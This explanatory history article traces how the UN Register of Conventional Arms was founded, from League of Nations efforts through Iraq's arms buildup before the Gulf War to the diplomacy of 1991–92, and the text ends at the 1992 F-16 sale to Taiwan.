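# The founding of the UN Register of Conventional Arms after the 1991 Gulf War

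## What is the UN Register of Conventional Arms, and what was tried before it?

The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms is a public record of the international trade in major weapons, based on figures that governments submit each year. Conventional arms are weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones. The UN General Assembly set up the register on 9 December 1991, in resolution 46/36 L, about nine months after a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait.

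Each year the UN asks every member state how many weapons of certain kinds it imported and exported in the previous calendar year, and from or to which countries. The Register covers seven categories: warships, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, battle tanks, other armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, and missiles and their launchers. Size limits exclude smaller items. *Developing the UN Register* (Chalmers and Greene, 1997) gives the minimums at that time as a calibre of 100 millimetres for artillery, 750 tonnes for warships and a range of 25 kilometres for missiles.

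Each government enters its numbers on a standard form for its annual report, called a return. A government that traded nothing in the seven categories can send a nil return. The UN also invites governments to provide background information, in any form, on their policies, their holdings (the weapons already in their forces and stores) and their national production (the weapons they buy from their own industry).

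The standard return covers only imports and exports, so the Register records weapons moving between states, not the total each state holds. A country that has 3,000 tanks and buys another 50 abroad reports 50. If it buys the 50 from a factory at home, it reports none. A transfer occurs when weapons, with title and control, pass from one state to another by sale, grant, credit or barter. A government that ships tanks to its own troops overseas has made no transfer, because it still controls them.

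According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Register neither limits the arms trade nor provides for verification. Its only built-in check, as Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf (1993) point out in *Arms Watch*, is that the exporter and importer should both report the same deal. They often do not. Hungary reported importing 100 tanks from Belarus in 1996, but Belarus reported no exports to Hungary. Chalmers and Greene attribute such mismatches to clerical mistakes and to differences in how countries interpret the categories and decide when a transfer takes place.

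### The bodies involved

Each member state has one vote in the General Assembly, which had 159 members in 1988. The Assembly's resolutions on arms are only recommendations, so a state that never reports to the Register breaks no legal obligation. Most of the bargaining over these resolutions happens earlier, in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security and also includes every member state. Governments submit drafts there, merge and revise them, and vote. The drafts that pass go to the full Assembly for a second vote.

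A different body, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, negotiates treaties. An Assembly resolution in the UN disarmament yearbook (United Nations, 1989) describes the Conference as the "sole multilateral negotiating body on disarmament". The Conference has a limited membership and decides by consensus, so any one member can hold up a decision.

The Security Council can make decisions that bind states. In 1963 it called on states to stop selling arms to South Africa, with only partial success, and in 1977 it made the embargo mandatory. But each of its five permanent members (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such a decision, and according to Laurance and colleagues, the same five were the world's leading arms exporters for most of the 1980s. Binding rules on the arms trade would therefore have needed the consent of the main sellers.

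### Transparency and openness

Governments came to call this kind of reporting "transparency", using the word more narrowly than in ordinary speech. The United Nations' *Study on ways and means of promoting transparency in international transfers* (1991), which recommended a register, distinguishes transparency from openness. In the study, openness means a state's general policy of making military information public, which depends on how that state is governed. Transparency is the systematic supply of information on specified military activities under a formal or informal international arrangement.

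A secretive government can therefore be transparent about its tank imports, and an open one can publish its whole defence budget without joining any arrangement. But the experts considered transparency feasible only when participating countries find that it serves their security interests. This let closed states join without changing how they governed themselves. The experts also accepted in advance that a state that saw no advantage in reporting would probably not report.

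Transparency in this sense can mean that governments share information only with each other, as the European states exchanging military data did at the time, or that they send it to a central collection. The Register's founders chose a collection that anyone could read. In his preface to the report by Laurance and colleagues, Ian Anthony called this an uncharacteristic step for governments and said their reasons remained unknown.

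### The League of Nations and its yearbook

The idea of making the arms trade public was already old by then. In 1919, Article 23 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, entrusted the League with "general supervision of the trade in arms and ammunition" with countries where the common interest called for control. A convention concluded at Saint-Germain the same year would have put this into practice by having a central League office receive and publish copies of all export licences. Twenty-three states signed it, but the arms-producing countries had decided to ratify together or not at all, and the convention failed when the United States did not ratify.

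The League did succeed in publishing statistics. From 1925 to 1938 its secretariat produced a yearbook of the trade in arms and ammunition. The first volume covered 23 countries, and the last covered 60, plus 64 colonies, protectorates and mandated territories, which was wide coverage for the period. The yearbook gave the value of imports and exports from governments' own trade statistics, but each government classified and valued arms in its own way, so the figures were generally not comparable. The United Nations experts later observed that these statistics also practically left out heavy artillery, tanks, warships and military aircraft. The Register, by contrast, counts heavy weapons by number and does not record their price.

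The League also published a second yearbook, on the peacetime strength and equipment of armed forces, which was close to a record of arms holdings. It ran to fifteen volumes between 1924 and 1938.

A conference in Geneva in May 1925 tried to make publicity about the arms trade a legal duty. Its draft convention would have required governments to license exports of arms designed for war, and to publish details of the warships and the numbers of aircraft they sold abroad. This caused considerable controversy because the rules did not cover weapons that a country made for itself, so countries without an arms industry would have had to reveal everything they acquired while producers would not. The rules never gained legal force. A special committee produced a new draft in 1929 that also covered production, and the World Disarmament Conference took it up in 1932. By April 1935 a committee of that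 conference had agreed unanimously that the world needed effective control of the manufacture and trade of arms, but it could not agree on the measures, and rearmament then ended the work.

### Proposals and talks during the Cold War

After 1945 governments made much less effort. The United Nations experts explained that publicity seemed less urgent because states now largely controlled the trade themselves and used it to hold their alliances together. Newly independent countries were also equipping armies for the first time. Laurance and colleagues estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the value of the trade during the Cold War.

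The first UN proposals came from small states. On 30 November 1965 Malta submitted a draft resolution, which the UN catalogues under *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1965). It would have invited the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a forerunner of the Geneva Conference, to work out a system for publicising arms transfers through the UN.

Denmark returned with a more definite plan in 1968, co-sponsored by Iceland, Malta and Norway. According to a copy of the United Nations record, its representative told the Assembly that the Secretary-General should ask governments whether they would accept an obligation to register all their imports and exports of conventional arms, ammunition and implements of war. He called this "a limited step towards disarmament and arms control", but it was much more ambitious than the Register of 1991, which imposes no obligation and leaves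 out ammunition and most smaller weapons. In the same speech, he regretted that outside countries had continued to deliver weapons to the civil war in Nigeria.

Neither draft won enough support. Who opposed them is harder to establish, since the 1991 study records the failures without naming the opponents.

The next attempt came in November 1976, when Japan introduced a draft in the First Committee. It asked for much less than Denmark had, requesting only a factual study by the Secretary-General of arms transfers and the views of member states. After consultations with Pakistan, Japan accepted changes that extended the draft to arms production. India then moved to adjourn the debate. The committee's report, the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (1976), shows that the motion passed in a roll-call vote by 51 to 32, with 33 abstentions, and the draft never came to a vote.

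The majority consisted of the Soviet Union, several of its allies, and many countries that bought their weapons abroad, among them Egypt, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico voted with them, as did Cameroon, which had co-sponsored the draft a few days earlier. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Colombia voted to continue the debate. States may vote to adjourn without opposing the substance, and the report gives no reasons for the votes. But the draft by then covered production too, so the complaint of 1925 cannot have been the only objection. Many importing states did not want the UN to study the subject even with production included.

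The idea kept some supporters outside the UN. In *Control of the manufacture and trade of arms* (1976), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe recalled the Maltese and Danish drafts and urged its members' governments to propose a public register of production and trade in selected major weapons. Some states again suggested a register at the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament in 1978, but the final document called instead for consultations between major suppliers and recipients on limiting transfers.

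Meanwhile the two largest suppliers, the United States and the Soviet Union, had tried to restrain the arms trade through the Conventional Arms Transfer Talks. They did not plan a public record. The 1991 study dates the four rounds to 1977 and 1978, while Laurance and colleagues place the talks in 1978 and 1979. The two sides struggled to agree even on which items to control, and the talks did not continue.

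### An unofficial register in Stockholm

While governments argued over whether to record arms transfers, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) had already started doing so. Sweden founded the institute in 1966, and the Swedish parliament provides most of its money. SIPRI began its arms transfers project in 1967 and included a register of the arms trade in its first yearbook, for 1968/69. It has maintained the register ever since, with a database of deliveries that goes back to 1950. In 1975 it published a book-length register of major arms deals with 97 third world countries.

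SIPRI's researchers used public sources to record individual deals, including the number, type and model of the weapons. Other bodies, notably the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, also published figures, but Laurance and colleagues argue that only SIPRI's data were both timely and specific enough to show the military consequences of the trade. Their judgement may be partial, since SIPRI published their book and Wulf led its arms transfers project. However, the UN's own experts also used SIPRI's figures in 1991 to describe general trends, while noting that not every state recognised them.

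The first returns to the Register, for 1992, give some idea of how much outsiders could miss. Governments reported 1,676 large-calibre artillery systems, where SIPRI had found 564. For combat aircraft, SIPRI's figure was higher, at 447 against 270 in the Register, partly because some governments read the category narrowly and left out armed trainer aircraft. By the late 1980s, a reader could already learn a fair amount about who was selling tanks and fighters to whom, but there were no figures that governments themselves had supplied and would have to answer for.

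### The resolution of December 1988

The Arms Control Association's *1991 Arms Trade Control Efforts and Their Echoes* says the idea of a register began circulating at the UN in 1988. Malta had raised it in 1965, but the work that led to the Register was continuous only from 1988.

The effort began with Colombia. Ernie Regehr, a Canadian who later sat on the expert group, recalled in Peace Magazine's *The Importance of Being Ernie* that countries such as Colombia were having trouble with illicit weapons linked to the drug trade. On 7 November 1988, Colombia and Italy each introduced a draft resolution on arms transfers in the First Committee. Australia, Cameroon, Costa Rica, Peru and Sweden co-sponsored Colombia's draft, which the United Nations lists as *International arms transfers* (1988). Within days the two delegations merged their texts, and the United Nations entry for the final revision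 names twenty sponsors, including West Germany and the United Kingdom.

The Assembly adopted the merged text on 7 December 1988 as resolution 43/75 I. The resolution listed three reasons for concern about arms transfers: their effects in regions of tension, their effects on social and economic development, and the growth of illicit and covert trafficking. It asked member states to consider tighter national controls, ways to avoid buying more arms than they needed for legitimate security, and more openness about transfers worldwide. It did not use the word "register", but it asked the Secretary-General to study, with the help of governmental experts, ways to promote transparency in arms transfers "on a universal and non-discriminatory basis". The study was due at the Assembly's session in autumn 1991.

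According to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (1988), 110 states voted in favour, 38 abstained and Djibouti voted against. The Soviet Union, which had helped to shut down the debate in 1976, now voted yes, as did France and the United Kingdom. The United States had moved the other way and abstained, as did China. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria, which had all voted to adjourn the debate in 1976, also abstained, as did Iraq and Kuwait. Abstention was a softer position than these importers had taken in 1976, but the Assembly was only commissioning a study, which did not require states to report anything.

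The experts, who eventually numbered eighteen, held the first of their four sessions in New York in January 1990. The second closed on 27 July, six days before Iraq invaded Kuwait.

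## How did Iraq build its arsenal before 1990, and who supplied it?

Iraq acquired much of its arsenal during its war with Iran, which began with Iraq's invasion in September 1980 and ended with a ceasefire in August 1988. Iraq, a country of about 18 million people, published no inventory of its weapons. By Western estimates, it had roughly 5,500 tanks, more than 3,000 artillery pieces and about 700 combat aircraft just before it invaded Kuwait.

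Some of Iraq's tanks were British-made Chieftains that its army had captured from Iran during the war. According to *Arming Saddam* (1991), a briefing by the British pressure group Campaign Against Arms Trade, the British government gave a company owned by its Ministry of Defence permission to repair them in 1982, but Iraq reportedly never placed the order.

### How much Iraq imported

Several organisations tracked Iraq's imports, but they measured different things. SIPRI counts deliveries of major weapons and gives each a value that indicates the volume of military equipment, not the price. A tank therefore adds the same amount to the total whether the buyer paid in full or received it as a gift. US government figures are estimates of selling prices and also include spare parts, construction, training and other services.

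The fullest US series on arms deliveries came from Richard Grimmett of the US Congressional Research Service. His *Conventional Arms Transfers to the Third World, 1983-1990* (1991) put deliveries to Iraq over those eight years at $39.6 billion, not adjusted for inflation. That was 13.7 per cent of all deliveries to the Third World, a category that excluded Europe, the two superpowers and a few other rich countries. Only Saudi Arabia received more, at $48.1 billion. Iran received $14.5 billion.

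Other estimates also put Iraq at or near the top of the world's arms importers. Campaign Against Arms Trade ranked it as the biggest importer of major weapons in the first half of the 1980s, and second to India in 1986 and 1987. A table from James Adams's book *Engines of War* (1990), reproduced in *Arms Exports, 1984-1988*, ranks Iraq first for those five years, with imports of $16.0 billion in 1985 dollars, compared with India's $14.3 billion. The Library of Congress country study of Iraq cites a US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimate that Iraq imported about $24 billion of military equipment between 1981 and 1985.

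Iraq's arms imports had fallen steeply by the time it invaded Kuwait. By Grimmett's figures, deliveries averaged about $6.5 billion a year in 1983–86 and $3.4 billion in 1987–90. In 1990, with a UN embargo in force from 6 August, they came to $1.1 billion, and Iraq ranked only sixth among Third World recipients. Its arsenal did not shrink with its imports, because most weapons delivered in 1984 were still usable in 1990.

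Grimmett counted about 6,400 tanks and self-propelled guns delivered by all suppliers to the whole Near East between 1983 and 1990. Iran, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Egypt were also importing arms in those years, and Iraq was losing tanks in battle, so many of Iraq's 5,500 tanks had probably arrived before 1983.

### The main suppliers

The Soviet Union supplied about half of Iraq's imports by value. The table gives Grimmett's estimates of deliveries in billions of current US dollars.

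| Supplier | 1983–86 | 1987–90 | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 12.2 | 7.4 | 19.5 | 49% |
| France, United Kingdom, West Germany and Italy | 5.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 16% |
| Other European countries | 3.6 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 16% |
| China | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 10% |
| All others | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 8% |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All suppliers | 26.1 | 13.4 | 39.6 | 100% |

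France's share is much larger in SIPRI's data than in Grimmett's estimates. According to Campaign Against Arms Trade, SIPRI's 1989 yearbook attributed 47 per cent of Iraq's major weapons during the war with Iran to the Soviet Union and 28 per cent to France. In Grimmett's estimates, France and three other countries together account for only 16 per cent. The two sources cover different periods and use different methods. France sold Iraq advanced aircraft and missiles, which weigh heavily in an index of major weapons, while the US figures also include ammunition, spares and services from many smaller suppliers.

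Anderson (1992), in *The International Arms Trade*, compared several of these sources and found that they agreed on the main point. By SIPRI's count, the Soviet Union, France and China, all permanent members of the Security Council, together provided over 80 per cent of the arms Iraq acquired between 1980 and 1990.

China's share also depends on whether arms are counted by number or by dollar value. In 1983–86 it delivered 1,440 tanks and self-propelled guns to the Near East, more than the Soviet Union's 1,115. But Chinese tanks were cheap, so they added relatively little to the dollar total. Most of China's arms deliveries to the region, by value, went to Iraq and Iran.

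Grimmett's zero for the United States excludes the value of commercial sales by American companies, so Iraq could still have had American equipment. *Arms Merchants in the Gulf War* (Stork, 1984), drawing on SIPRI's yearbook, lists 60 Hughes helicopters among US support for Iraq.

### How Iraq could buy so much

Iraq urgently needed weapons for the war, and at first it had oil money to pay for them. Its military spending rose from 6.9 per cent of gross domestic product in 1979 to 29.1 per cent in 1984, according to SIPRI figures cited by Campaign Against Arms Trade. The 1984 total was $31.6 billion at 1988 prices, including soldiers' pay and all other military costs as well as imports.

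By 1983 Iraq's oil revenue was falling while the cost of the war was still rising, and it increasingly fought on borrowed money. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other Gulf monarchies feared an Iranian victory and lent it tens of billions of dollars. The CIA's wartime assessment *Iran-Iraq* concluded that both sides' ability to keep fighting depended more on their finances than on suppliers' willingness to sell. By then Iraq had agreed to buy $22 billion of arms since September 1980, compared with $4.6 billion for Iran.

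Suppliers also gave credit. By August 1990 Iraq owed French arms companies £2.16 billion, and the French government was due to sign a credit agreement covering this debt on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait. Britain guaranteed a loan of £250 million in 1983 on the condition that Iraq did not spend it on military equipment for the war with Iran. But as Campaign Against Arms Trade pointed out, a loan for civilian projects could free Iraq's own money for weapons. Britain kept lending after the ceasefire and raised its annual export credit from £175 million in 1988 to £340 million in 1989.

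Competition among sellers made it hard for any one of them to limit Iraq's arms buildup. When the Soviet Union stopped deliveries in November 1980 and did not resume them until mid-1981, Iraq turned elsewhere. The Library of Congress lists France, China, West Germany, Italy, Brazil, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Egypt among the other suppliers it approached. The interruption also strengthened Saddam Hussein's wish for a domestic arms industry. Grimmett observed that the main West European exporters sold largely for economic reasons, and that China wanted foreign currency and could supply basic weapons cheaply and in quantity.

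A 1987 SIPRI report identified 26 countries that had supplied arms to both sides in the Iran-Iraq War, though not always with their governments' knowledge. China was among them, and was Iran's largest supplier between 1987 and 1990.

Many Western governments preferred Iraq to Iran. The Iranian revolution of 1979 had brought a hostile clerical government to power, and Campaign Against Arms Trade noted that many people in British government, business and the press saw Iraq as a necessary counterweight. Britain declared itself neutral but trained Iraqi military personnel throughout the period and stopped training Iranians after 1982.

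### Weapons, machinery and covert supply

Iraq obtained its heaviest weapons mostly through sales that the exporting governments had approved. The Soviet Union sent tanks, artillery, helicopters, missiles and MiG aircraft. French companies sold Mirage and Super Etendard aircraft and Exocet anti-ship missiles. Most of these belong to the seven categories that the Register later adopted, so governments could have reported them on its standard form. The form would not have covered the Roland anti-aircraft missiles that Stork lists as coming from Spain, because their range is about 6 kilometres and the Register's minimum is 25. It also has no place for the small arms, ammunition and spare parts that several countries sent.

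Iraq also bought equipment and technology with both civilian and military uses, known as dual-use goods. The best-known British case is Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool maker in Coventry that an Iraqi-controlled company bought in 1987. It exported computer-controlled lathes to Iraq under government licences, and Iraqi factories used such machines to make munitions. British prosecutors put three of its executives on trial in 1992 on charges of misleading the government about the purpose of the exports. The trial collapsed after evidence from Alan Clark, a former trade minister, undermined the claim that they had deceived the government.

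West German companies played a large part in Iraq's chemical weapons programme. The laboratory supplier Karl Kolb and other firms sold equipment for a complex near Samarra that Iraq presented as a pesticide plant and used to make poison gas. Anderson quotes the American legislator Howard Wolpe, who said in 1991 that technology from the United States, Germany, France and the Soviet Union had built an Iraqi "monster".

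A register of major weapons would not have recorded any of this machinery or the weapons that Iraq made with it. It would have counted the delivery of Soviet Scud missiles as a transfer, but not the modifications Iraqi engineers made to extend their range.

Britain also supplied Iraq with military equipment that was neither weaponry nor civilian machinery. Under guidelines applied from December 1984, the British government refused to supply "lethal" equipment to Iran or Iraq and rejected new orders for defence equipment that would significantly help either side to prolong the war, but it could still approve other military equipment. In July 1985 Iraq received 300 military Land Rovers and a large quantity of radar equipment. Radar can be as useful to an artillery unit as another gun, and Colin Chandler, the head of the British defence export office, said in 1986 that there was no such thing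 as a non-lethal weapon. But neither the vehicles nor the radar would have fitted the Register's categories.

Other supplies reached Iraq covertly or through third countries. Stork reported that Austrian 155-millimetre howitzers, which are long-range artillery guns, arrived by way of Jordan. Guns of that size are well above the Register's minimum calibre, but Austria could have reported an export to Jordan, and the records would have listed the guns as Jordanian unless Jordan or Iraq reported the second transfer. Iraq also bought cluster bombs from Chile, and none of the Register's seven categories covers bombs.

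In April 1990 British customs officers seized large steel tubes bound for Iraq. The paperwork described them as pipes for the petrochemical industry, but they were sections of the barrel of an enormous gun. A voluntary report by the exporting government would have been of little use, since the sellers had not declared a weapon.

### What governments and researchers knew

SIPRI and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency both published estimates of Iraq's arms purchases. On 19 June 1990, six weeks before the invasion, the Congressional Research Service issued *Trends in Conventional Arms Transfers to the Third World by Major Supplier* (Grimmett 1990). The report put deliveries to Iraq at $27.7 billion in 1982–85 and $18 billion in 1986–89, in current dollars, and ranked Iraq second to Saudi Arabia for new purchase agreements in 1982–89.

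Readers of that report would have seen Iraq as a large customer whose orders were declining. Grimmett estimated deliveries to Iraq in 1989 at just over $1.9 billion. He discussed the end of the war mainly as one reason the arms market was shrinking, and asked whether the decline would continue. His figures covered transfers and did not include a total for the weapons Iraq already held.

Much less was public about individual deals. The British government did not publish a list of export licences for military equipment, and it refused to answer parliamentary questions about specific sales, citing commercial confidentiality. In October 1990, after the invasion, it declined to give even the annual value of its arms sales to Iraq, although it had released similar figures for Malaysia. Campaign Against Arms Trade had to piece together its account from newspapers, military magazines and statements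 in Parliament.

Governments knew more about these sales than outsiders did. In Britain, a group of military and civilian experts met to assess the military significance of licence applications for Iran and Iraq. In the United States, Anderson reports, Secretary of State James Baker acknowledged within two weeks of the invasion that his country should have been more concerned about the unregulated arms market.

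### Did the imports cause the invasion?

Edward Laurance, who helped to design the Register, wrote for the Arms Control Association twenty years later that the international community had quickly realised that the arms exports "had led directly to conflict". Imported tanks, artillery and aircraft gave Iraq the means to overrun Kuwait in two days, but they do not explain why it chose to invade or why it did so in August 1990.

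The timing fits Iraq's financial troubles better. The war with Iran had left Iraq heavily in debt, including to Kuwait, which would not write off its loans. Oil prices fell in the first half of 1990, and in July Iraq accused Kuwait of lowering them further by producing more than international agreements allowed. It also accused Kuwait of taking oil from the Rumaila field, which lies across their disputed border.

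None of these grievances fully explains the invasion either. Campaign Against Arms Trade notes that Kuwait had agreed to cut its oil production before Iraq invaded, so the quarrel over output cannot have been the only motive. Saddam Hussein later argued that Kuwait belonged to Iraq because it had been part of the Ottoman province of Basra, but that claim was much older than the crisis and does not by itself explain why Iraq attacked in 1990. By seizing Kuwait, Iraq could escape a debt, gain oil and settle the border at once.

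Saudi Arabia received more arms than Iraq between 1983 and 1990 but did not invade another country, which also weakens the idea that large imports lead to war. Iraq's record suggests that war partly drove its imports, since it attacked Iran in 1980 and did much of its buying afterwards to keep that war going. Laurance himself wrote in the same article for the Arms Control Association that the general link between arms exports and conflict "remains elusive", and that cases like Iraq's were hard to find.

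The purchases helped give Iraq the means to invade Kuwait. They also contributed to its motive, because weapons bought on credit added to the debt it was trying to escape. But Iraq could probably have taken Kuwait with far fewer weapons, since Kuwait's armed forces had only about 20,000 members and Iraq's army had nearly a million. The size of the arsenal mattered more after the invasion, when Iraq appeared able to threaten Saudi Arabia, and other governments had to assemble a very large force to drive it out of Kuwait. In August 1991 Grimmett wrote that the build-up had "facilitated" the invasion, and the evidence supports this more modest claim better than Laurance's.

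## How did the war turn into a proposal for a register?

The UN arms embargo on Iraq stayed in force after the war, but another country might still buy a huge arsenal from several sellers at once, mostly with the approval of the sellers' governments. During 1991 governments proposed several ways to prevent this. Most would have restricted what exporters could sell. A register would just record the sales, and it was the only one of these measures that the UN had adopted by the end of the year.

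### Doubts in 1990

The UN's expert group on arms transfers was halfway through its work when Iraq invaded Kuwait, and it was not certain to recommend a register. Eugenio Plaja, an Italian ambassador who chaired its first two sessions, warned in a paper for a 1990 UN symposium, quoted by Laurance and colleagues, that a general register "might prove somewhat difficult to establish in the first instance". He asked governments not to overlook smaller steps, such as standard reporting methods that two countries or a region could adopt. Yasushi Akashi, who headed disarmament affairs at the UN, thought a conventional arms register had no chance of being accepted there.

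Governments were nonetheless becoming more willing to discuss conventional arms. In May 1990 the UN Disarmament Commission, a forum open to all member states, reported that "restraint and greater openness" could help with arms transfers. In November NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped their tanks, artillery and aircraft and required them to tell each other how many they had. The war added urgency to work the UN had already begun.

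Plaja died before the group finished. Ian McDonald, who headed the secretariat of the defence export office that helped to sell British weapons, replaced him as chairman for the last two sessions. The first opened on 21 January 1991, four days after the coalition began bombing Iraq.

### The British proposal

The fighting ended on 28 February. On 8 April John Major, the British prime minister, proposed a UN register of arms sales at a special European Council in Luxembourg, a meeting of the leaders of the European Community's twelve countries. Hansard (1991), the official record of the British Parliament, quotes him as saying its purpose was "to monitor the scale of arms build-up in any one country". Britain's ambassador to the UN began promoting the idea in New York.

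This was a marked change for Britain. Six months earlier, under Margaret Thatcher, the government had still been withholding figures on its arms sales to Iraq. The press had since uncovered a good deal about those sales. Laurance and colleagues trace much of the support for a register to investigative reporters, who published lists of the companies that had supplied Iraq and what they had sold. They add that governments had at first shown some enthusiasm for regulating the arms trade itself, but by the spring of 1991 had begun to see openness as the minimal first step available to them.

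Japan also formally proposed a register, and Canada's prime minister, Brian Mulroney, launched an initiative against the spread of weapons.

### The American plan for the Middle East

The United States began instead with a plan for weapons in the Middle East. President George H. W. Bush had promised Congress on 6 March that he would act on the issue, and he announced the plan on 29 May at the US Air Force Academy. The plan, detailed in White House (1991), called for the permanent five to agree on guidelines for restraint. They would avoid "destabilizing" transfers, tell each other in advance about certain sales, meet regularly, and exchange an annual report on what they had transferred. Any supplier that thought another was breaking the guidelines could call for consultations.

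The plan proposed that Middle Eastern states stop buying, making and testing surface-to-surface missiles and stop producing material for nuclear bombs. But it set no limit on their tanks or aircraft, and the guidelines would still let them acquire the conventional forces they "legitimately need".

According to James Lewis, an American negotiator who describes the talks that followed in *Multilateral Arms Transfer Restraint*, the administration also wanted to head off Congress, which was considering new legal restrictions on arms exports. Some members of Congress wanted a complete halt to American arms sales to the region. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that they welcomed Bush's plan, but that several leading Democrats expected the pressure for a halt to grow unless he produced something more concrete on conventional arms. Lee Hamilton, a senior Democrat on foreign affairs, called the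 plan "a step in the right direction" but wanted more. Time magazine's report was blunter, with the headline "The Ban That Isn't."

### The experts' recommendation

The UN experts met for the last time from 24 June to 5 July 1991 and approved their report unanimously. They recommended a universal and non-discriminatory register of arms transfers, covering buyers as well as sellers. They wanted one that governments could set up promptly, with comparable figures from every country and room to expand later. They suggested making it voluntary at first and left the details for the UN to work out.

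The experts expected a register to help in two ways. A government that does not know what its neighbour is buying may assume the worst and buy more itself, so reliable figures could calm an arms race based on a misunderstanding. Figures could also give early warning of a dangerous build-up. The experts admitted that publicity could backfire, since a government that learned its rival was becoming much stronger might buy more weapons in response.

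The early-warning argument fits Iraq better than the argument about misunderstandings, since the war over Kuwait did not begin because a neighbour had exaggerated Iraq's strength. But early warning would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the experts treated limits on arms transfers as outside their task.

The eighteen experts included officials from the United States, the Soviet Union, Egypt, Brazil, Indonesia and Zimbabwe. Their agreement did not bind their governments, but it gave the idea support well beyond Western Europe. No expert came from France or China, both major arms suppliers to Iraq. When the Secretary-General sent the report to the General Assembly in September, he wrote that he attached "the greatest importance" to the proposed register.

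### Endorsements in the summer of 1991

On 28 and 29 June, a week before the experts finished their work, the European Community's leaders announced that its twelve member states would present a resolution at the next General Assembly to set up a register.

The permanent five held their first meeting on arms transfers in Paris on 8 and 9 July 1991. British ministers gave slightly different accounts of what it decided about the register. Major told Parliament that the meeting had "endorsed our initiative" (Hansard, 12 July 1991). Lord Caithness later made the weaker claim that the five had agreed "to support continued work on a register" (Hansard, 21 October 1991). Agreeing only to that would have committed a reluctant government to very little, and China did not take part in the Assembly's vote on the Register in December.

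A week after Paris, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in London for their annual economic summit. Their *Declaration on Conventional Arms Transfers and NBC Non-proliferation* (1991), issued on 16 July, blamed the Gulf conflict on a country's ability to acquire "a massive arsenal that goes far beyond the needs of self-defence". The leaders promised to work for the early adoption of a register in which every state would report its arms transfers after they had taken place. They also urged greater openness about total holdings and a procedure for asking a state to explain its figures. Both measures would have made it easier to recognise a dangerous build-up than a list of the year's deliveries would.

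The leaders wanted "transparency, consultation and action". They meant the register to provide the transparency, and they also wanted exporters to discuss their sales with each other and refuse any that would be destabilising.

### Why the stronger measures stalled

Limits on sales to the Middle East had the same weakness as the draft convention of 1925, because they would have restricted countries without an arms industry the most. Israel made its own tanks, artillery and ammunition, while the Arab states depended mainly on imports, according to a second report in the Los Angeles Times (1991). The limits on nuclear programmes in Bush's plan, by contrast, would have affected Israel most. Exporters also disagreed about where restraint should apply. The United States had proposed starting with the Middle East, while Britain wanted worldwide guidelines.

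Under the most ambitious proposal in the suppliers' talks, a government planning a large sale would notify the other four in advance. They could then check the sale against the guidelines and object through diplomatic channels. They would also see a buyer's combined orders from all five, which would have made it harder for a country to build an arsenal piecemeal, as Iraq had done. Lewis recalls that the idea did not trouble the United States, whose law already required the government to notify Congress of proposed sales. France and China strongly opposed it.

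He does not give their reasons, but with advance notice, competitors would have learned about a sale while they could still try to win it or stop it. In later talks on a wider export regime, many governments feared that the United States could block their sales but they would have no such influence over American sales.

The five also had to decide what counted as a transfer. Laurance and colleagues report that the five made some progress on which types of weapon to discuss, but could not agree whether to control orders or deliveries. If governments exchange information about orders, they have time to object. By the time of delivery, the factory has built the weapons and the buyer may have paid for them. A register could record deliveries because it did not need to stop them.

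Senior officials from the five met again in London on 17 and 18 October 1991 and agreed on common guidelines for exporting conventional weapons. Laurance later wrote for the Arms Control Association that the communiqué did not mention a consultation process. That seems to be mistaken or to refer only to the guidelines. A British minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, 28 November 1991) that the five had also agreed to inform each other about transfers to the Middle East and to exchange information "for the purpose of meaningful consultation". He did not mention advance notice, over which the five were still divided.

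The European Community instead tried setting criteria for judging arms exports. Its twelve members published seven at the June summit in Luxembourg and added to them in Lisbon in 1992. The criteria lasted longer than the suppliers' talks, and the European Union later built its code of conduct on them. Governments could accept them fairly easily because each government applied them through its own licensing system and decided for itself whether a sale complied. Major told Parliament in November 1991 that British arms exports were already "wholly consistent" with the similar London guidelines, so by his account Britain did not have to stop selling anything to comply.

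Europe's new treaty offered another model, a regional ceiling on the number of weapons each country could hold. Neither Bush's plan nor the G7 declaration proposed one for the Middle East. A ceiling requires governments to reveal what they have, and European states had spent years exchanging military information before they accepted one. The Middle East had no comparable exchange, and many of its governments had yet to make peace with Israel. Multilateral talks on arms control in the region began in 1992. The European ceilings also led NATO countries to pass many of their surplus weapons to allies, which helped make Greece and Turkey major importers.

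The G7 governments also sought to control exports of the kind of civilian machinery that Iraq had bought for its weapons programmes. Lewis describes a plan to restrict sensitive industrial exports to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, along with goods that might help terrorists, such as hang gliders and inflatable boats. The plan was moving towards agreement when Bush left office in January 1993. Participants in a conference at the Ditchley Foundation recognised that even determined controls of this kind could only delay a buyer with enough money.

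### The end of the suppliers' talks

The permanent five continued to meet in 1992. Laurance counts two more meetings that year, while UNIDIR's *President George H.W. Bush unveils his Middle East Arms Control Initiative* gives three rounds in all. The five still had not agreed on advance notice when Bush announced, on 2 September 1992, that the United States would sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, which China regards as part of its territory. He made the announcement at the Texas factory that built the aircraft, which Chalmers and Greene misidentify as F-15s.

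The State Department's press guidance for the announcement, *Taiwan* (1992), justified the sale of US fighters to Taiwan by citing the age of Taiwan's air force and China's purchase of Su-27 fighters from Russia. Bush also faced an election in two months. Whitaker's *Peking anger at US fighter sale* (1992) reported that the sale could bring the manufacturer about $6 billion and save nearly 6,000 jobs in Texas, a state Bush needed to win.

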